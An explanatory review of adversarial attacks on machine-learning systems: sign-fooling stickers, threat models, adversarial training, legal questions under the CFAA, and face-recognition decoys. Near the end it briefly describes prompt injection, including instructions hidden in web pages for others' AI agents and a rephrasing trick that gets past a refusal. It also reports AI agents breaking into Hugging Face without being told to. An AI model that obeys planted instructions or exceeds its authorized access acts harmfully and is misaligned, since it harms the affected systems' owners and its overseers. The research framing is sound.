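False signs do not always work either. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. A pattern the size of a road sign stopped the car, but the pattern on a single T-shirt was too small and failed in all ten runs. Splitting the pattern between two pedestrians also failed when they stood still, but the car stopped in up to half the runs when they walked alongside it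 and kept the halves lined up from the camera's viewpoint. This car evidently needed the false sign in view for some time, unlike the commercial cars that could store a real sign after one second.

An attacker may not need machine learning. Jalopnik's *Hackers Could Confuse Driverless Cars By Manipulating What They See* suggested that a black marker and some poster board might work just as well, and mentioned a Carnegie Mellon professor whose Tesla had read a highway junction sign as a 105-mile-per-hour speed limit. Adversarial stickers are worth the extra trouble mainly to someone who wants to fool the car without people noticing anything wrong.

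### Newer attacks and newer cars

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked sign classifiers with near-infrared light, which cameras can detect but people cannot see. An attacker can switch the light on remotely when a targeted car approaches. The attack had high success rates against 12 models from up to 20 meters away, but the researchers tested only the models, not a vehicle's response.

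The original sticker method also still works on some modern classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two paper bars on a real 35-mile-per-hour sign. Four standard classifiers, each shown the sign from four distances, were right in only 6 of 16 cases. A training method meant to make them more robust raised this to 12. The attacker had not designed the bars for these classifiers, so an attacker who knew them might fool them more often.

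Defenses can also fail because they have too little time to work. *AdROD* (2026) tested a defense in a simulated car that stops only after detecting a sign in at least three frames, two of them consecutive. One version of the defense follows the sign's movement across frames before it activates, and at high speed the camera recorded too few frames for this to work.

Some newer driving systems have no separate sign reader. A single neural network may plan a path directly from camera images, so an attacker can try to change the path itself. In *Off the Rails* (2026), printed-style patches raised one such planner's collision rate on a recorded drive from 16.7% to 33.3%, but never made it leave the road or drive the wrong way. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports success rates of 73.5% to 76.0% against three simulated systems that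 use models trained on both images and text. Those attacks were made without access to the models' internal workings.

Neither study put its patches in front of a real car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) called for tests on physical vehicles in which the car's reaction changes what its camera captures next. Until researchers run such tests on current self-driving cars, the simulation results give manufacturers good reason to check their systems, but they are poor estimates of how often an attack would succeed on the road.

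## How does a security researcher's view of an attacker differ from the one used in machine learning?

Machine-learning researchers usually describe an attacker by how much the attacker may change an input, while security researchers consider what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, and what resources the attacker has. A defense built against an attacker who fits one description may not help against an attacker who fits the other. The stop sign is a good case for comparing the two descriptions.

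### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on a set of examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, looked instead for the model with the smallest average error after an attacker has changed every example in the worst permitted way:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

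In the formula, x is the picture, y is its correct label, and θ (theta) stands for all the numbers the model learns. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker may add any perturbation δ from a permitted set, S, and picks the one that makes the loss as large as possible. E is the average of this largest loss over all the pictures, and training adjusts θ to make that average as small as possible. Here a defender changes the model in response to the attacker, whereas the stop-sign team attacked a model that stayed the same.

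The set S usually limits the *L∞ norm* (L-infinity), which is the largest change to any single number in the picture. A common limit is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. With that limit, a color value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and the attacker may change every value in the picture by up to 8 at once.

Suppose two models have these average losses:

| Model | Unaltered pictures | After the worst permitted change |
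|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training would prefer A, and the min-max formula would prefer B.

Finding the exact worst change is usually too hard, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. Like the search for the stickers, this method changes the picture in many small steps, but it tries to raise the loss. It starts from a random point within the limit, and whenever a color value goes past the limit, the computer moves it back.

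They then trained the model on the altered picture with its correct label, a method called adversarial training. To check the search, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, which suggests but does not prove that the search was finding nearly the worst change. Under their strongest attacks, their best model for handwritten digits was still right more than 89% of the time, and a model for small color photographs was right 46% of the time.

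This way of describing an attacker became standard partly because it is precise. Anyone can refute a claim of robustness by finding one permitted change that fools the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, pointed out that without a stated threat model, such claims are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Two teams that use the same pictures and the same limit can also compare their results directly. For some defenses, researchers can even prove that no permitted change will alter the model's answer, which would be hard to prove for every alteration that "looks like graffiti".

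Carlini and colleagues also gave a reason to search for the worst case even when no attacker is expected. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an attacker's search might find it quickly.

### The stop sign, described twice

A security threat model for the stop sign starts with a person on the sidewalk. The table compares that person with the attacker in the formula.

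| | Norm-bounded attacker | Attacker on the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model's answer as wrong as possible | Make a car drive through the junction |
| Knowledge | Usually everything about the model | Perhaps only the make of the car |
| Access | Every pixel of the picture | The sign and whatever is near it |
| Limit | Size of the change | Money, skill, time and the risk of getting caught |

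The stickers are far outside the norm limit. Suppose a patch of the sign has red, green and blue values of 180, 30 and 40, and the attacker covers it with white, which is 255 for all three. The largest change is

255 − 30 = 225,

or about 28 times the usual limit of 8. A proof that a model resists every change of up to 8 therefore says nothing about this sign. But the sticker costs almost nothing to print, and a person can put it up in a minute. Most of the cost is in the design, which took expertise, many photographs and a copy of the classifier. Somebody who had already paid that cost could give the design to others.

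The norm-bounded attacker can do things the person on the sidewalk can't, such as change the sky behind the sign and set each pixel exactly, so neither attacker is strictly stronger than the other.

A security researcher would also ask whether the attacker needs stickers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, suggested that an attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. These attacks take no knowledge of machine learning, work in any light and from any angle, and already happen. Wind also blows signs over, so a self-driving car has to be safe when a sign is missing.

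Stickers still suit an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that subtlety sometimes helps, but argued that a norm limit makes it a strict requirement when it rarely is one.

### Attackers who do not need to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues, who were at Google Brain and Princeton, found that well over fifty papers on defenses described the same attacker, who receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real situation in which an attacker would face these limits, and sorted the possible situations by what the attacker is free to submit.

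| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could detect | None that they found convincing |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that has to get past a face scanner and a guard |
| Anything that carries certain content | Spam or malicious software |
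| Anything at all | A fake face held up to a stolen phone |

The boxing match shows why the size of a change can be irrelevant. The pirate has to get the video past software that recognizes copyrighted broadcasts. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight.

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether resistance to small changes carries over to larger ones by attacking the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within its stated limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit and the area right around it unchanged. A person could still read every digit, but the classifier got none of them right. They also drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. This required no knowledge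 of the model's internal workings, and the classifier made a mistake after a median of six tries.

The two attacks are good evidence that a model can learn to resist one kind of change without learning what makes a digit a 7. They don't refute the original claim, which covered only changes within the limit.

Defenses can also have a price when nobody is attacking, because many of them make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Suppose a defense loses 2 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 30 on attacked ones. If q is the share of inputs that come from attackers, the defense increases overall accuracy only when

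30q > 2(1 − q), so q > 2/32, or about 6%.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a comparison of real models in which the break-even rate of attack was 7.1%. That figure is calculated as if all mistakes were equally harmful. One successful attack on a car at a junction could do more harm than many ordinary errors, so a defense would be worth having at a much lower rate of attack.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, had helped to establish the norm-bounded problem and disagreed with part of the argument. His co-authors held that a model with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied in a section of the same paper that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and reuse one, so a few predictable errors can be worse than many scattered ones. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might help security later.

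### Is the small-change test still necessary?

Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues that contains the best-known defense of norm limits. They conceded that the norm-bounded attacker is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. However, they argued that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so the test can expose insecure models even though passing it does not show that a model is secure.

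This argument is convincing when the realistic attacker can do everything the norm-bounded one can. Someone who uploads a picture to a website controls every pixel, so they can exploit a model's weakness to small changes. The argument is weaker for the stop sign. A camera may blur away a small change, and the attacker can't alter the background, so a model could fail the small-change test and still correctly read every sign an attacker could actually make. In practice, the two weaknesses have tended to occur together, since researchers have used printed objects to fool many of the models that fail the small-change test.

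According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two co-authors had chosen small changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, expecting its solution to help with harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions mostly worked by training directly on the score, and they did not seem to help with the harder ones.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) takes the criticism further, arguing that research on provable defenses does not match what makes a model secure and may even harm security. A proof is valuable if readers remember its conditions, but it could do harm if a company took a certificate about pixel values as evidence that its cameras were safe from stickers.

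### A model inside a product

Evtimov and Kohno, who had both worked on the stop-sign paper, returned to the question with four researchers at Microsoft. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) is based on an assessment of machine-learning systems that millions of people used. Evtimov did the work while at Microsoft, and the team had full access to the systems. They did not name the product or publish measurements, so the paper is an experienced team's account rather than an experiment that others can repeat.

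They agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that small pixel changes were not the main danger. Most attackers could not make such precise changes and had no reason to limit themselves to small ones. Simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to prevent.

Many of the flaws they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Suppose a product checks identity photographs with one model that detects a face and another that identifies it. If the first lets through a drawing of a teapot, the second may still return somebody's name, because nobody trained it to reject images without a face. Making each model more accurate on real photographs would not fix this. The car researchers had found a similar pattern in code that connected parts from different suppliers.

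#### Making attacks expensive

Evtimov and colleagues did not expect anyone to build a model that never fails, so they recommended raising the attacker's *work factor*, a term from the 1970s for the effort needed to break a system. A good defense makes much more work for the attacker than for the defender.

For example, the team noticed that even with full knowledge of the software, an attacker seldom succeeded on the first attempt. A system could therefore stop answering after several suspicious inputs. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker with unlimited attempts needs 20 on average. With a limit of three, the chance of ever succeeding is

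1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

This works best for an online service that can recognize the same attacker again. It does little against someone who can open new accounts, or who buys the product and practices on it at home, as the car researchers did.

The way a system receives its input also affects how hard it is to attack. An attacker who can send image files to an online service may simply send a different image. If the system uses its own camera, the attacker has to make a physical object or project a picture onto something, which takes more skill and equipment. Attacks could be harder still if the system also required input from a second kind of sensor.

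The team also noticed that physical adversarial examples were unstable on video. The model might give the attacker's label in one frame and a different one in the next, so they suggested treating sudden changes as a sign of attack. Later experiments with simulated cars only partly support this, because researchers redesigned the attacks and got past tracking.

Another suggestion was to have several models check each other, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined several weak defenses and found that the combination was not much stronger than its parts against an attacker who knew about all of them. Those defenses all examined the same picture, so the result does not rule out combining a camera with a different kind of sensor. Evtimov and colleagues themselves listed as an open question whether one input could fool both a model and the model guarding it.

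#### Where ordinary security advice stops working

Programmers normally write checks that reject invalid input, such as a message that is too long, before it can do harm. Such checks are much harder to write for pictures. Evtimov and colleagues thought a car should ignore a stop sign printed on a poster, but the usual training datasets do not distinguish printed objects from real ones. Data for detecting fake speech was also limited. The standard dataset had 18,000 utterances, while one for recognizing speech had over 65,000. A model trained to reject fakes may itself be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

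Another common recommendation is to publish a design so that outsiders can look for flaws. Publishing a machine-learning model also gives attackers its learned numbers, which they need for the most efficient attacks. The designers whom the team met preferred secrecy. Secrecy is not a good long-term defense, since secrets leak, but publishing a model is riskier than publishing an encryption method.

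Updating the models was also a problem. In some systems, other code relied on a certain pattern in the old model's answers or had stored large amounts of them. Engineers had to run the old and new models side by side until they had enough new data, so models with known flaws stayed in use for a long time. The team found it quicker to leave the main model alone and put separate defenses in front of it, which engineers could replace when a new attack appeared.

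They also called for a public database of model failures, like the one that already existed for software flaws. If one company's camera misread a sign, a carmaker at another company could then learn from the error.

### Who brought threat models to machine learning?

Machine learning had threat models well before the Washington lab began attacking classifiers. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli complained that many recent papers dated the field from about 2014, when small changes to images became a popular subject. They traced the field to work on spam filters ten years earlier.

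Some of that work came from the University of Washington, before the lab existed. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a filter and a spammer in which every change to an email has a cost. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the email past the filter, and makes them only if the benefit is greater than the cost.

Suppose an email scores 5 points too many to pass the filter. The spammer can misspell "free", which removes 3 points at a loss of 1 unit of value, or add the word "meeting", which removes 2 points at a loss of 1. Misspelling the product's name would remove 4 points at a loss of 6, because fewer readers would know what to buy. The spammer can pass the filter with the smallest loss, 2, by misspelling "free" and adding "meeting", and will make both changes if a delivered email is worth more than that.

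This attacker has a goal and a budget, unlike the norm-bounded attacker. But Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew everything about the other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd, at Washington, and Meek, at Microsoft, called that unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about an unknown filter to get past it.

In March 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley presented *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which classified attacks in three ways. The first was whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished system. The second was whether the target is one particular input or any input that works. The third was whether the attacker wants to get something harmful past the system or to cause so many errors that its owners switch it off. They also estimated how much work one kind of attack would take. Kohno had not yet started at Washington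 at the time.

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability much as a security researcher would. It limits the distance an attacker can move an input, as Mądry and colleagues later did, but says that this distance should reflect the attacker's effort. For spam, the distance might be the number of words changed. For a malicious PDF file, the paper notes that removing content was not feasible, so an attacker could only add to it. A fixed limit on changes to pixel values uses the same mathematics but loses most of the connection with effort.

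The stop-sign team therefore joined a field that already had threat models, although many newer papers on images made little use of them. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues described themselves as joining "a growing chorus" of similar criticism.

### Testing a defense against someone who has read about it

The security habit of testing defenses against attackers who adapt to them also came into the field largely through other people. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which Athalye wrote with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how the defense works.

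Without such a test, a defense can look much better than it is. Some defenses make a model's output change erratically in response to tiny changes in the input, so the usual search can't find the direction that raises the loss, even though adversarial examples still exist. As Carlini and colleagues explained, an attacker who knows about the defense can find that direction another way, for example by sending the model many pictures and studying its outputs.

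In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues at Stanford, Google, the University of Tübingen and MIT attacked thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of each. The inventors of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

Nearly all of the thirteen papers had reported adaptive attacks on their own defenses, whereas almost no defense papers did so in 2017 and about a third did in 2018. But many researchers were reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adjusting it to theirs. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defense needs its own attack. The test depends on researchers seriously trying to break something they have just built, which is close to what Kohno was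 asking of his students.

### Is the field making progress?

In *Position*, a 2025 paper about language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote that even resistance to small pixel changes remained largely unsolved after a decade of work. They thought the newer problems were harder. An attacker may send a language model any text, so there is no natural equivalent of the limit of 8. Researchers also disagree about which answers count as harmful, and companies change their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

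The attacker is now realistic, as the critics of norm limits had asked. Rando and colleagues discussed the view that the field looks less successful only because it has stopped working on toy problems. But progress against a realistic attacker is much harder to measure. Rando and colleagues recommended that researchers state whether each paper is about a real security risk or about understanding how models fail. An attack on a product can be worth reporting even if nobody can define the problem exactly, while scientific work should use problems narrow enough to score. This seems a fair way to settle the argument over norms, and it is close to what Gilmer and colleagues recommended in 2018.

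People also disagree about what is missing. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) calls for more work on defenses, but considers the objection that plenty already exist and companies can't easily use them. A defense may slow a product down, cost too much or require new hardware. Evtimov and colleagues had similar difficulty with updates. The 2026 paper answers that better ways to deploy defenses will not be enough if too little is publicly known about them.

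### The "security mindset" in AI alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought Kohno and Schneier's phrase into discussions of AI alignment. His 2017 essay *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* quotes Schneier on how hard the mindset is to teach. Yudkowsky uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining particular attacks and blocking each one, and "security mindset" to mean the deeper approach of trying to make a system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible. For instance, a company can guard its password file, or it can store the passwords in a scrambled form that would be of little use to a thief. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI needs the deeper approach because a system that searches hard for ways to achieve a goal may find flaws that its designers never imagined.

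Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that machine learning is unlike computer security. In security, an intelligent opponent looks for the one flaw that will defeat the whole system. Pope argued that machine-learning systems often tolerate changes that would break ordinary software, and that their developers face no such opponent unless they create one by accident. Adversarial examples show that a model that handles accidents well can still fail when somebody searches for a weakness. In the stop-sign study, a person outside the system did the searching, so experiments with stickers cannot settle Yudkowsky and Pope's disagreement about whether training could produce an opponent inside it.

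## Is fooling a machine a crime, and can it protect people?

It is still unclear whether the main American law against hacking covers someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a car. Ryan Calo and David O'Hair of the University of Washington's law school examined the question with three of the researchers from the stop-sign study (Evtimov, Fernandes and Kohno) in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018). They argued that courts could do harm by reading the law too broadly or too narrowly. The question is hard partly because the techniques that fool a car can also protect people from face recognition.

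### What the law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986. By popular account, President Reagan raised the subject with his advisers after watching *War Games*, a film in which a teenager gets into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. The Act covers nearly any computer with some link to interstate commerce. It excludes pocket calculators, but one court has counted a mobile phone as a computer.

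The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and obtain information. It is also a crime to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally cause damage without authorization. There must generally be further harm, such as $5,000 in losses, an injury or a threat to public safety, unless the target is a government computer used for justice, defense or national security. Penalties go up to 20 years in prison, and victims can sue.

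### Stickers near a rival's plant

Calo and colleagues imagine an engineer at a driverless-car company who finds a way to deface a stop sign so that the company's cars speed up instead of stopping. The founder takes the company's cars off the road, then defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmitted "information" to the car, which is a computer, and that this endangered the public. Courts have stretched "transmission" before when safety was at stake. One applied the Act to a defendant who had jammed a police dispatch station with a radio signal. The Act would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the competitor's cars and changing their software.

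The defense would answer that the founder did not bypass a password or any other security measure. The car's camera is there to look at signs, and it is hard to call changing a sign a transmission, like the flood of messages that shuts down a website. The defense could also cite the case of a gambler who discovered that pressing the buttons of an electronic poker machine in a certain order made it pay out. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but found no hacking, because the gambler had not bypassed any security. The decision is unpublished, which limits its weight as a precedent.

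Calo and colleagues thought the question was close and did not settle it. The founder would be unlikely to escape punishment either way, since defacing road signs and injuring people are presumably crimes under other laws. The more important issue is what else would count as hacking if the prosecutor won.

### If the law reaches too far

A shoplifter wears makeup that causes a store's face-recognition software to mistake them for someone else, though staff and other customers notice nothing odd. Like the founder, the shoplifter has deliberately shown a camera something that will be misclassified, so if the founder's stickers are a transmission, the makeup probably is too.

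A traveler who dislikes surveillance might wear the same makeup at an airport. Because the cameras there belong to the government and serve security, a prosecutor might not have to show any harm. Calo and colleagues expected most people to see this as a reasonable way to protect one's privacy, but they could not find anything in the Act that would distinguish it from defacing the stop sign. The Act also punishes attempts, so they asked whether someone who defaces a sign has attempted to attack every car that passes, including those with a human driver.

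Researchers have a similar problem, because the Act has no exception for research. In a panel discussion published by the UW Tech Policy Lab as *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024), Kohno said that a 2003 study of voting-machine software might not have gone ahead without guidance from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. This is one researcher's memory, and Kohno was on EFF's board by then, but it shows how legal worries can stop a study before anyone sues.

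### If the law stops short

If tricking a machine is not hacking, companies may have less reason to build machines that are hard to trick. The CFAA does not make anyone liable for designing a vulnerable product. The pressure to build secure products comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against a company whose poor security amounts to an unfair or deceptive practice. But its cases have been about break-ins and exposed personal data.

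Calo and colleagues acknowledged that it may seem inconsistent to warn against both a broad reading and a narrow one. They answered that the FTC could treat a product's weakness against known tricks as a separate kind of unfairness, without anyone deciding that tricking is hacking. They also recommended clarifying the CFAA and exempting research into how well AI systems resist attack.

At the 2024 panel, Cindy Cohn, EFF's executive director, disagreed with Calo about the exemption and favored leaving tricking machines outside the Act altogether. Exceptions sound good in theory, she said, but nobody had been able to use the one for security research that had been in American copyright law since 1998. Calo asked whether she would want to defend a kid whose altered stop sign caused a pile-up of self-driving cars. Cohn replied that there were other ways to make that illegal.

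She seems right about the stop sign, but her answer is less reassuring for a trick that breaks nothing and physically hurts nobody. In another of the 2018 cases, an employee with permission to use a drug-dosing model reconstructs patients' personal data by asking it unusual questions. Without the CFAA, a prosecutor might have more trouble finding a law that applies.

### What has changed since 2018

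The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Court held that a police officer had not exceeded authorized access by using a law-enforcement database for an unofficial purpose, according to EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025). The trade publication PYMNTS summarizes the rule as covering only people who enter off-limits areas of a computer, not those who misuse data they are already allowed to see.

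This helps a researcher who has only broken a website's terms of use. It does less to settle the case of the stop sign, because the Court interpreted the Act's wording on access, while the best argument against the founder relies on the separate offense of causing damage. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes the Act's application to adversarial attacks on AI as a significant open question.

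The argument has since spread to *prompt injection*, in which someone gives a language model instructions that override the ones its developers or user intended. Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, argues that getting a model to ignore its restrictions is a crime under the Act because it gives the user access to parts of the system that the developers had not authorized. Kilovaty would have prosecutors pursue only the harmful cases. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls this kind of reading a stretch. If a model refuses to help with a password-cracking tool, a user may still get the code just by asking a different question, such as a request for an example for a cybersecurity class.

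The closest parallel to the stop sign is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page for somebody else's AI agent to read. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* points out that the attacker only edits their own page and the agent then uses its valid credentials, so on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has accessed anything off limits. In a 2026 dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the court held that the user of an AI tool, not the tool itself, accesses a website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). If other courts extend that holding to an agent that has been tricked, the victim would be the person who "accessed" the data.

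#### Protection for researchers

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. The policy did not change the law, and researchers can still face civil suits, as WSGR's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) warned.

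It also may not cover everyone who tests AI, since someone checking a model for bias, for example, may not be looking for a security flaw. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws, asked the department for guidance on AI and then wrote its own voluntary safe harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if a third party sues, according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The safe harbor does not protect researchers who study the products of companies that haven't adopted it.

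Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI, four of them already law, and found that none creates an offense for researchers or gives them a safe harbor. Connecticut comes closest to offering one, because its definition of a cyberattack requires a lack of authorization and so excludes tests that the system's owner has agreed to.

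#### Responsibility for makers

The other danger, that makers escape responsibility, became a political issue in 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody had tricked these agents, but the legal problem is similar. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, who would not pursue a CFAA charge under the present law. Prosecutors have to prove that someone intended the unauthorized access, and no employee had told the agents to hack anyone. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, replied that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. Others suggested FTC enforcement, as Calo and colleagues had for products that are too easy to trick.

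### Hiding a face behind other people's photos

In one of the 2018 cases, teenagers use bad data instead of stickers. They send a lender's AI system thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated as cautious people. One of the teenagers, who has plenty of skateboarding pictures online, then gets a loan and defaults. Washington researchers later also fed a system misleading data, in their case to protect people from face searches.

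A face-search company collects named photos from social media. A neural network converts each face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (typically 128 or 512). Photos of the same person have similar embeddings. When somebody submits a picture of a stranger, the company calculates its embedding, finds the most similar ones in its database, and returns the matching photos and the profiles they came from.

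People cannot control the pictures that strangers and security cameras take of them. They can alter the photos they post from now on, but the company already has their old ones, and those will still match. In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) therefore proposed that volunteers alter their own photos so that the network places them near photos of the person who needs protection, then post them for the company to collect. These decoys still look like the volunteers to a human viewer.

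To make a decoy, a computer starts with a volunteer's photo, x, and looks for the alteration δ that makes

D(f(x + δ), v)

as small as possible, without changing any color value by more than a limit, ε (epsilon). Here f is the face-recognition network, v is the target position near the protected person, and D is the distance between the two embeddings after the computer scales them to the same length. The search method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used to attack their own models during training.

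Suppose a search returns the five closest photos, and Ana has three photos in the database, at distances of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 from a new picture of her. Volunteers add six decoys at 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.35. The five closest are now

0.15, 0.18, **0.20**, 0.22, 0.25,

so only one of the five results is really Ana. Someone who investigates all five could still find her, but has four other names to consider. One more decoy at 0.19 would push Ana's photo from third place to fourth, so a search that returned only the three closest photos would miss her.

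#### Where to aim, and how many decoys

The choice of target matters greatly. When all the volunteers aimed at the same photo of the protected person, the closest match was still the right person 80% to 90% of the time. When each aimed at a randomly chosen photo of that person, this fell to about 20%. The researchers also tried the average position of all the person's photos. They call this the most effective target in their introduction, but in their tests it was less effective than random photos when the search returned a short list. It was better at keeping the person out of lists of a hundred and needed fewer decoys to have an effect.

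If the volunteers have a copy of the search company's network, the paper estimates that they need two to four decoys for each unaltered photo of the protected person. Elsewhere it gives a more cautious figure of at least five for fewer than half of the closest matches to be correct.

Without a copy, they have to design decoys on other networks and hope that these also work on the company's. To improve the odds, the researchers designed each decoy on two networks at once and randomly cropped, brightened and added noise to the picture during the search, a technique they took from Athalye's work. They then tested the decoys on Microsoft's Azure face service, whose workings they did not know. It identified the protected person less than 10% of the time, but only with 36 decoys for every unaltered photo and a limit on changes more than twelve times as high. For somebody with 50 photos already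 in the database, that is the difference between 100 to 200 decoys and

50 × 36 = 1,800.

Few people have friends who would post 1,800 altered photos for them. The researchers suggested that a social media company could coordinate the work or alter the photos itself. The decoys also have to come from many volunteers. If most came from one volunteer, a search for the protected person would point to that volunteer, who might then face the stalker or the police instead.

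The main tests of FoggySight used only 19 people, with 50 photos each. The researchers called it a proof of concept that could give people plausible deniability, and warned that it was not enough for anyone who must avoid being found.

### Photos that teach a model the wrong thing

A photographer may be happy for people to look at a collection of pictures but not for a company to train a model on it. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) tried to make such a collection useless for training. All four authors were at the University of Washington.

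They put the same kind of mark on every picture in a category. A model in training can then take a *shortcut* and get the right answer by recognizing the mark, which is easier than learning what an airplane looks like. The shortcut works perfectly on marked pictures but fails on unmarked ones. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that the changes made by several related methods were so regular that even a linear model, one of the simplest kinds, could easily learn them.

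The Washington team tested three kinds of mark.

- **Bright pixels.** The computer picks a few positions at random for each category and sets them to maximum brightness in all of its pictures. In the small pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, the weakest version changed an average of 22 of 3,072 color values.
- **A watermark.** Each picture gets its category's number in half-transparent handwritten digits. Airplanes are category 0, so every airplane gets a zero.
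- **Patches of light and shade.** The computer lays overlapping squares over the picture, each of which multiplies the color values under it by 0.9 or 1.1. A value of 100 under two lightening squares becomes 100 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 121.

A model trained on the unmarked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly labeled more than 70% of new ones. Training on pictures with any of the three marks reduced this to 40% or less. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the bright pixels and the watermark reduced accuracy from over 50% to under 30%. One ImageNet model reached about 90% accuracy on the marked pictures it had trained on, so it had learned the marks very well.

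These are large losses, but the models had evidently still learned something about the objects, since guessing would be right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The method also requires control over a whole category. A publisher can mark every picture in a collection before releasing it, but someone posting holiday photos cannot mark everyone else's.

### A photo cannot change after someone has copied it

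*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) raises an objection to any protection of this kind. Users must alter a photo before posting it, but a company that copies the photo can take as long as it likes to find a model that the alteration does not fool. One such model is enough to expose every photo the company has already collected.

Researchers tested Fawkes, a face-protection tool with over 500,000 downloads, and a similar tool called LowKey. Both worked well against an older model, which had error rates of 55% to 77% for protected users and 8% for others. But Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a model published in March 2021, and so did a later update to Fawkes. LowKey failed against a model the researchers built from OpenAI's CLIP, which had come out in the same month as LowKey.

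A company that doesn't want to wait can run the public tool on its own photos and train a model to ignore the changes. This brought the error rate for protected users down to the rate for everyone else. The researchers also built a detector that found altered photos with 99.8% precision, so a company could discard them.

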